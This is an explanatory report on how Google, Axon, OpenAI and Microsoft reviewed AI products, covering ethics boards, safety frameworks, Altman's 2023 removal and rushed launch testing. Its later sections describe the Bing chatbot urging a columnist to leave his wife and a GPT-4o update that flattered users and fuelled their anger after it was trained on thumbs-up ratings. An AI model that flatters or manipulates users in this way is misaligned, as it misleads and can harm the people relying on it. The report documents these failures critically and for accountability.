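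A year later Google rewrote the AI Principles and removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Google's *Responsible AI* attributes the change to a "global competition" for leadership in AI and a belief that democracies should lead. The company now assesses whether the benefits of a project "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 version applied nearly the same test where there was a material risk of harm, but it ruled out the listed uses whatever their benefits. A reviewer who objects to a weapons project can no longer cite a ban and would have to argue that the project's benefits do not substantially outweigh its risks.

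Senator Markey's office published a letter to Google that called the new language vague. Google says it will still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and its product policies still forbid some uses, such as illegal ones. When Google made the change, it named no project that the old list would have stopped, so the revision was not clearly an override. The revision would not by itself have reversed the lending or emotion decisions, because Google based them on concerns about bias rather than on the deleted list.

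### How Google reviews Gemini now

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind now approves model releases. Applications built on the models go through separate expert reviews. The AGI Futures Council, which brings together senior managers and Alphabet directors, only advises on long-term questions about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities).

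Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds for severe risks, covering help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or could undermine human control. If a model reaches one of the most serious thresholds, the developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may release the model to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that argument. The framework's governance section does not name this body or list its members.

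When assessing misuse risks, Google is formally allowed to consider what other developers' public models can do and how well those models are protected. OpenAI's framework has a similar allowance. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer applies it, the least careful one lowers the standard for the rest. OpenAI now faces competitive pressure from Google too. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman declared his own "code red" over Gemini in December 2025.

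The framework would probably not have stopped Bard. Bad diving advice can kill someone, but the thresholds describe harms on a much larger scale, and the framework treats a model that reaches none of the thresholds as an acceptable risk for its purposes. It leaves everything else, including fairness, to Google's other reviews. In its report a year earlier, Google (2025) described the requirements for models and applications as having "a focus on safety, privacy, and security". Google may well test for bias as part of safety, but it has not published a fairness score that a Gemini model must reach.

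Google has published the results of its reviews inconsistently. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and would publish the information later. When the card appeared, the company said it would issue a fuller safety report once per model family. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a commitment it made at the 2024 Seoul summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks.

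Google did better with Gemini 3 in November 2025. At launch, it published a report that compared the model with the framework's thresholds and explained why the company considered it safe to deploy. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access, and independent evaluators including Apollo Research also assessed the model. Outsiders can therefore examine much of the evidence Google relied on, but not what its own reviewers recommended. Google's description of the Launch Review forum also omits how often the forum has delayed or refused a release.

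## Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

In 2018 Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun and is the largest American producer of police body cameras, set up a more open form of review than Google's. It appointed outsiders to an AI ethics board, showed them unreleased products, and let them publish their conclusions. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on its body cameras. In 2022 the board voted against a drone armed with a Taser, and less than three weeks later Axon announced that it was developing one.

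### Access without a veto

The board had 11 members when it published its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), and 12 by the time of the drone vote. Members included computer scientists, lawyers, privacy specialists and people with police experience. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested others. It offered each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. It also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, towards the cost of staffing the board. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a founding member of the board and later chaired it.

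The board could advise Axon but had no power to approve or refuse a product. In return, Axon promised in writing to let it discuss any new technology with substantial ethical risks, and to consult it before launching one. Members signed confidentiality agreements covering products in development. They could speak freely about a product once Axon made it public, but had to keep its details confidential if it never reached the market. A board under these terms can't easily show the public its clearest successes, which are the products a company quietly drops.

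Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited to join the board declined, some because of the confidentiality agreements. When the board started, about 40 organisations wrote to ask it for more members from heavily policed communities and to ask it to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras.

### The 2019 advice on face recognition

The board discussed three possible uses of face recognition: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. It gave no verdict on any of them, but concluded that the technology was too unreliable for body cameras under real conditions. It also found that the technology made more errors with women, people of colour and the young.

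The report recommended that companies stop quoting a single figure for accuracy, because a system can fail by flagging the wrong person or by missing the right one. In an invented example, cameras scan 10,000 people, 20 of whom are on a list. A loose setting finds 18 of them but also flags 100 people who aren't on the list, while a strict setting finds 12 and wrongly flags five. The loose setting may be reasonable in a search for a missing person with dementia. If the list is of wanted people, it could send officers who expect a dangerous suspect towards 100 innocent people.

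Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, accepted the recommendation and said in a statement quoted by Complex that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". The company had told the board that none of its staff were then working on such a product, so it gave up possible future sales rather than existing ones. The board's advice was also provisional, as it asked Axon to wait until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. The board said it would then consider whether any use on body cameras could be justified.

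Axon also followed the board's advice on other products. It withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon had rejected the board's advice on some earlier occasions, according to the same statement.

### A year of discussion and an 8–4 vote

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. A handheld Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A remote Taser might let them stop that person without killing anyone or putting themselves in danger.

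*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of work on the proposal. Board members quickly dismissed some uses, such as crowd control at protests. They then designed the most defensible pilot they could, in which police would use the drone only as an alternative to firearms when approaching someone would endanger an officer. Local legislators would have to authorise it. A human would decide each time whether to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was within the rules. Police would publish a report after every use, and Axon could disable the drones of any customer that misused them.

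The board then voted on whether Axon should run the pilot if it adopted every safeguard. Eight members voted against and four in favour. This was a demanding way to review a product, and it made the result more informative because Axon could not address the majority's objections simply by agreeing to the safeguards.

The four supporters thought the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. The majority took the chance to reduce these deaths seriously but doubted that police would keep to the conditions. Courts often shield officers from lawsuits, and officers dismissed by one force find work at another. Florida police agencies employed nearly 1,100 previously fired officers in an average year. The pilot was designed for an ideal police department, but a successful product could spread to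 many of the country's 18,000 agencies.

The evidence on ordinary Tasers was inconclusive. A literature review that Axon paid for found only three studies that measured how the weapon affects police use of force. In Chicago, total use of force rose by 10 per cent after officers received Tasers and gun use did not fall, although incidents declined once Axon changed its training materials. In a British study, officers used force 23 per cent more often on shifts with Tasers, but the researchers had not assigned the weapons at random. In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers chose Tasers over more serious force, but they faced no danger. These results are too mixed to show that a drone would increase violence, but they give reason to doubt that each Taser shot would replace a gunshot.

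### Uvalde and the school drone

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later, an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going ahead with a Taser drone and would present it as an answer to school shootings. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman called an emergency meeting and repeatedly urged Axon not to announce the plan.

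Smith announced the project on 2 June. Under his plan, drones would wait in school ceilings until a teacher pressed a panic button, and a trained pilot would then remotely fly one at the attacker (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). The pilot would use cameras throughout the school to find the target.

The board had briefly discussed using the drone in schools but had never evaluated that use or proposed safeguards for it. Members doubted the plan could work, because mass shooters often wear body armour that stops Taser darts, and a drone can't open a classroom door. Axon suggested cutting openings in the doors. Members also feared that schools would use the cameras to punish pupils for minor offences. Black students would bear more of that risk, since they are four times as likely to attend a heavily monitored school.

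Smith told the Associated Press that he had gone public partly because the police at Uvalde had waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman, as MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported. He argued that schools needed an alternative to more people with guns, and that parents, legislators and educators should join the discussion early. Axon later estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of fatal police shootings. The company did not share its analysis when asked, and the estimate does not show how often a drone would have worked.

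Smith also defended the board's lack of power. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, he said that Axon had set the board up to bring in people sceptical of the police. He argued that if the board could govern the company, he would have to balance it with more members who favoured law enforcement, which would defeat its purpose. This is a reasonable argument against giving a panel of critics a veto, but it does not explain why Axon gave the panel only two days' notice, since the company could have listened for another month and still made the decision itself.

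Axon overruled the board's vote against a police pilot and bypassed the board on schools. It had promised to let the board discuss a risky technology from the time the company was "considering" it, so the promise covered the school plan even if Axon had only announced an idea. Nine members resigned, and they objected to more than the drone itself. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser in Chicago, had voted for the police pilot and still left. In The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, she said the school plan seemed like an emotional response nobody had thought through.

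### What stopped the project

Axon announced the drone despite the board's vote and private pleas. The board publicly condemned the plan the same day, in a statement that Axon itself posted on Twitter after a wave of criticism. The EFF (2022), a digital rights group that had a staff member on the board, urged people to challenge Smith in the Reddit session the next day, where he defended the project.

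On Sunday 5 June, Wael Abd-Almageed, a computer engineer on the board, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Later that day, Axon told Reuters it was pausing work on the drone, according to Al Arabiya English's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The members published their formal statement on Monday.

That order of events makes the resignations the most likely trigger, since three days of criticism had not been enough. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity, because a resignation hurts a company mainly when people hear about it. Smith said only that he was acting "in light of feedback". The vote probably also mattered, because it let reporters write that Axon had ignored its own advisers, which is more damaging than a disagreement among experts.

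Axon also had no revenue to lose by pausing the school drone, and no customers were waiting for it. Smith called it "an idea, not a product" in a statement quoted by Police Magazine, and said it was a long way off. The case is therefore weak evidence that resignations would stop a finished product that a company depends on.

### Why resignation works only once

The members had leverage over Axon while they served on the board, because their reputations made its promises about ethics more believable and they could withdraw that support by leaving. They lost this leverage when they resigned. They could also no longer see unreleased products, and their confidentiality agreements still applied, so their 2023 report could discuss only what Axon had already made public. The board disbanded soon after they left.

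Smith complained that the board members had resigned before Axon could hear and address their technical questions. Staying would also have had a drawback, because Axon could have kept developing the drone while saying that it was consulting its ethics board. They had already tried a vote, private appeals and a public rebuke, so they had few milder options left.

In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders. A year later, The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* found that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that the company's website had no reports from it and no longer carried the old board's. Axon did not directly answer when The Markup asked whether the council was advising it on armed drones. The company has since offered a year-end report for 2023 on its page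 *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, which describes the council as independent. The council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year, so its oversight depends heavily on who chooses them.

### Drones and face recognition since the resignations

Axon continued to explore the idea of an armed drone. By January 2023 Smith was discussing it with teachers and school boards, and in July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Sky-Hero had already developed a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. That September an Axon spokesperson told The Markup that the company was still researching a Taser drone but had none for sale.

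Axon does not appear to have put a Taser drone on the market since. According to DroneLife (2025), the Sky-Hero machines Axon offered to police carried cameras and microphones, with optional strobe lights to distract people. In May 2026, the radar company Echodyne (2026) announced a partnership with Axon. The announcement described drones that act as first responders and did not mention weapons.

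In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025), a copy of an Associated Press story. Up to 50 officers were to use the cameras until the end of the month, and CFWE Radio (2025) reported that no other force in the world had tried them. Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) still described the trial as under way in April 2026. Kate Robertson, a Citizen Lab researcher, called it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada. Neither Axon nor the police appears to have published the results.

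The trial closely resembles the use of a "most wanted" list that the board discussed in 2019. It did not clearly break Axon's promise, which covered commercial sales and applied only "at this time". The technology may also have improved enough to meet the board's conditions on accuracy and equal performance. The board had intended to judge that itself before Axon went ahead, but it had disbanded more than three years before the trial began.

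## GPT-4, the joint safety board and OpenAI's directors

Unlike Axon's advisers, OpenAI's directors could fire the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 they fired Sam Altman. Part of their case against him concerned what he had told them about the decisions of a review body that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board.

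### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a dangerous one. In 2021 the two companies set up the joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most advanced models before release. Microsoft explained the process to the British government in October 2023.

The two companies agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needed review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff from both companies prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The documents also covered attempts to attack the model and, where the companies thought it appropriate, evaluations by outsiders. The board also examined what the model could do. It had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, by the time Microsoft wrote to the government.

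Approval covered the model. Microsoft then ran its own review of the product built on it, during which it could add filters and other protections and measure their effect. A GPT-4 chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, therefore had to pass two reviews before the public used it.

In its description of the board, Microsoft did not name the members, give the thresholds or explain what would happen if the companies disagreed. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that Altman and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sat on the board, and that the board could roll back a release it judged too dangerous. If so, it had the power to decide, unlike Axon's advisers or the Google staff who assessed Bard. But Altman ran the company that sold the models, and Scott was one of the executives pressing to get them to customers quickly.

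Approval also meant less than it would for an aircraft or a drug, because there was no agreed test that a safe model would pass. The safety board's members could only judge whether the testing they reviewed seemed good enough. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert and OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, compared making AI models to alchemy in court testimony that Lopatto (2026) reported. She said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

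### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the joint safety board had reviewed it. The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times. By his account, the board found out from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft first told the newspaper that the test had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

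OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the fullest account, from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman. An employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that people had more or less ignored the episode.

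Microsoft ran the test, so it was responsible for the bypass, but Altman stayed silent afterwards. It isn't clear when he learned of the test, but he probably knew before McCauley did, because he reportedly sat on the review body that Microsoft had skipped and ordinary employees were already calling the test a breach.

Trying a model on a small group can reveal faults before everyone has it, but this would be a stronger defence of the test if the companies had acted on what they found. In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a Bing chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. The complaint doesn't prove that the chatbot was using GPT-4, but it described the kind of behaviour that made Bing notorious three months later.

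### Bing's public launch

Microsoft presented its new Bing on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had gone ahead despite OpenAI's warning against rushing GPT-4 into the search engine without more training. OpenAI had cautioned that it could take time to reduce the number of inaccurate or bizarre answers.

Microsoft's chatbot insisted to one user that the year was still 2022. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it told him that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. Most people found their answer within five exchanges, so the limit had little effect on ordinary users, and Microsoft began to relax it within days.

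Microsoft later listed the limit on exchanges among the steps it had taken to manage Bing's risks, but it introduced the limit ten days after the launch, in response to behaviour that its testers had either missed or underrated. Microsoft also did not mention the India test in its description of the launch.

None of this seems to have done lasting harm, and the quick repair supports Microsoft's case for releasing products in stages. But the episode reflects poorly on the joint board. If the board could roll back a release, OpenAI's members could have pushed for that rather than only giving a warning, and there is no public sign that they did.

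### What Altman told the directors

The second failure concerned what the directors knew about the joint board's decisions. In late 2022 Altman told them that a safety panel had approved several features of a forthcoming model, according to Farrow's summary of the investigation in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. Keach Hagey had given a similar account in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025, in which the joint board had approved only one of three enhancements to GPT-4.

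Toner had already made the general accusation herself in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Transformer transcribed in *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", which made it practically impossible for them to know how well the processes worked. Her statement fits the two magazine and newspaper accounts, but she may be the main source for both, and nobody has published the documents she obtained.

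Altman may have misremembered, or treated a review in progress as a finished one. Even so, directors who believed the safety board had approved something would have had little reason to ask about it again. Toner discovered the problem because she asked for the paperwork. The directors could have required it routinely, for example by having the joint board send its decisions straight to them.

Altman said in 2024 that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after the dispute, responded to Toner by citing an outside inquiry and did not address her individual claims. According to AI Directory, Altman admitted to mistakes in a blog post on 11 April 2026, after the New Yorker investigation, including avoiding conflict during the dispute with the board.

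A third episode, in 2023, involved GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. It is better documented because the main witness, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described it under oath. Jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company watched her video deposition in May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

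Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and its former general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. The review took place only because Murati doubted what Altman had told her and had direct access to the lawyers, which the directors ordinarily did not.

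Murati and Musk both now run competing AI companies, and either might gain from damage to Altman. But Murati was testifying under oath about a conversation she took part in, and other former colleagues had reported similar behaviour.

### The case for removing Altman

When the directors fired Altman, they announced only that he had not been consistently candid with them. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to put its public mission ahead of profit. In the 2024 interview Toner said that Altman, as chief executive, was the directors' main source of information about the company. If they couldn't believe him, they couldn't oversee the company's other work, including safety.

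The directors thought Altman had misled them or left them uninformed on several subjects, including the joint safety board. They learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Toner repeated this in sworn testimony, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview, so not telling the board may have looked less serious inside the company than it does now. Toner also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he described himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

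The dispute became personal in October 2023. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic, and she said Altman lied to other directors to try to push her out. Altman had some reason to be angry. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper, and at one point supported removing her from the board.

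Sutskever had nevertheless wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He described his role in a sworn deposition in October 2025, partly available as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had waited until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several left in quick succession. The independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora) then asked him for a memo, and he wrote a 52-page one accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

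Nearly all of the memo's evidence came from Murati, including the screenshots in its section on GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board. Sutskever did not ask Kwon for his version, and at his deposition Sutskever still didn't know whether the model had gone through the board. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati's later testimony suggests that Sutskever's account of her conversation with Altman was broadly right, but he had not checked it before using it to argue for firing Altman as chief executive.

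He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. The memo named several people who could have confirmed or corrected its claims, but as far as Sutskever knew, the directors had not spoken to any of them about it. Toner remembers a more careful process, with several weeks of intensive discussion and serious conversations with two executives. She thinks the directors had to keep their plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. She may be right, but the secrecy also left them with very few allies once they announced the decision.

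### Why he returned within days

The directors could legally choose the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for that person. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff and its access to Microsoft's money and computers. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. If enough employees accepted, the directors would still control OpenAI, but the company could no longer do much.

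More than 95 per cent of employees asked for Altman's return and the directors' resignation, according to Taylor's statement in Transformer. GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* reported that staff and Microsoft both put pressure on the directors. Employees who owned shares had a financial reason to sign, so the near-unanimity is weaker evidence of confidence in Altman than it seems. An engineer who thought the directors were right might have owned shares worth $2 million (an invented figure). If most of the staff had left for Microsoft, those shares might have fallen to $200,000, whether or not the engineer had signed. Signing made Altman's return slightly more likely and the loss slightly less likely, so this engineer had reason to sign, as did one who adored Altman.

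Many employees had money at stake because they were due to sell shares in an upcoming offer. Toner also said that some had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose him. Others signed because they cared about safety. According to a court report that SarkariForms republished, Rosie Campbell, who worked on one of OpenAI's safety teams, told the jury she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

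Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and the directors made her interim chief executive. Yet she supported his return because she believed OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The directors replaced her within two days, and employees complained about this in their letter. In testimony quoted by The Verge (2026), Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also said Murati had shown no interest in telling her staff that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision to remove Altman.

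This criticism has some force, because Murati could have given the staff a reason to take the directors seriously. But the directors made their plan depend on her, and they don't appear to have secured her public support before they acted. They also did not publish their evidence, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without examples.

The directors' own remarks made matters worse. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, since a nonprofit set up to make AI safe might do better to close than to build something dangerous, but the argument would have reassured few people whose jobs were at stake. Sutskever agreed that extreme circumstances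 could justify destroying the company but thought the actual circumstances were nowhere near that extreme.

That weekend the directors discussed an alternative, a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed it, that Toner seemed the most supportive, and that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. By later in the week he supported Altman's return.

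Toner has pointed out that Altman did not get everything he wanted. D'Angelo stayed, Altman did not immediately regain his own seat, and the new directors agreed to an inquiry. They also created the Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Toner and McCauley nevertheless argued in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand "the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Profit incentives, particularly Microsoft's position and the employees' shares, explain much of what happened, but not why the directors gave the staff no evidence. A better-prepared board might at least have kept Altman out for longer.

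### The outside inquiry

Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, oversaw the inquiry for the new board and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's removal, that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that his conduct had not required them to fire him. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond, which agrees with Sutskever's later testimony.

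According to Taylor's statement in Transformer, WilmerHale also concluded that the directors did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. OpenAI has relied on this finding in answering Toner, but both accounts can be true. Toner has also denied that any technical advance frightened the directors into acting. Her complaint was that they could not trust what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, and directors can reach that conclusion without believing that any particular model is dangerous. The finding does not establish that the reviews had worked, or that Altman had described them accurately.

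OpenAI did not release the full report to its employees or the public. Altman told the New Yorker that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on it. According to the passages thezvi quotes, a person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members told the magazine that doubts about the inquiry's integrity could require another investigation.

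## Testing and advice on ChatGPT features

The release of GPT-4o, six months after Altman's return, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 the company released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so much that it was withdrawn within days. In March 2026 it shelved a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with the chatbot. Staff or advisers had objected in all three cases. OpenAI held back only the erotic feature, and the objections may not have been the reason.

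### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May 2024 for GPT-4o, which would power ChatGPT. Under the framework, staff had to test whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The company had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously.

Testers completed the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal republished. Three people told the Post that safety team members had felt pressure to hurry to meet OpenAI's launch date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

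OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. OpenAI said it would allow more time in future.

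The two sides agree on most of the facts. The preparedness team held practice runs in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April its representative agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

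The fallback makes the party look less reckless, since OpenAI could have launched something either way. It was also a sensible way to give the testers some influence. If the tests had gone badly, the company would have had to give up the better model but could have kept its launch date, so executives would have had less reason to dispute the result.

But the plan could work only if the tests exposed a problem within the week and someone had time to understand it. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. A plainly dangerous result would probably have stood out despite the rush, but an ambiguous one, which might be a fluke and needs another experiment to settle, is much harder to act on when the launch is days away.

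There is no sign that the testers missed a catastrophic ability. Even the employees who complained expected the model to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the long-term risks of advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of rushed safety work at the company, but he had left in February, so he was not describing the GPT-4o tests.

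### The agreeable update of April 2025

A year later, an update to GPT-4o caused OpenAI a problem that catastrophe tests would not have detected. The update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

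By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer one published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company was unusually frank about how it had reviewed the update.

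OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT's behaviour by scoring its answers to prompts and training it to produce more answers like those that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

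The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | No failure reported |
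| Small user trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but it had not yet included their work in launch review. The company therefore had to decide whether some testers' bad feeling about the update was enough reason to withhold it despite its good scores. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

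OpenAI said that its hands-on testing of the new version had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But The New York Times later reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had tried the version, known internally as HH, found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. Management approved it anyway because users in the trial came back more often.

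The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. By then they all knew how the launch had turned out, and people tend to remember their doubts as stronger than they were. OpenAI wrote its account within days, but it had a reason to make the warning sound vague. In both accounts, testers raised a concern and OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial.

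OpenAI had also received a hint from outside its tests. In March, Altman and other leaders got a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The emails came before the April update, so withdrawing the update could not have removed the whole problem.

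### Why a measured gain beat an unmeasured worry

A user trial of this kind, usually called an A/B test, compares a group given the new version with a group that keeps the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 50,000 people, and that 72 per cent of those with the new version return the next day, compared with 70 per cent of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 0.6 points in fewer than one trial in twenty, so the improvement is almost certainly real. Across 500 million users, ten million more people would come back. Three out of eight testers think the model sounds wrong, but nobody in the meeting can convert their objection into a number of users to compare with that gain.

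Sycophancy can also improve the numbers a company does have, so the missing number was only part of the problem. People who are told their business plan is brilliant are more likely to press thumbs-up and to return. OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as part of both training and judging the update, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well at both stages. A much larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the model was good for them.

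The decision was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Experienced testers may dislike a new style simply because they are used to the old one. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it might have released very few if it had stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy. To know how much weight to give testers' unease, the company needed a record of how often it had proved justified, and OpenAI did not mention having one.

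Still, delaying the update would have done little harm. OpenAI expected it to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so the company could have kept the old version for another two weeks and hardly anyone outside would have noticed.

In its second explanation OpenAI promised several changes to how it approves launches:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination (stating invented things as fact), deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and the user trials looked good.
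- It would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would add sycophancy tests to launch review, and improve its other evaluations and its user trials.
- In some cases it would let volunteers try a new version before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

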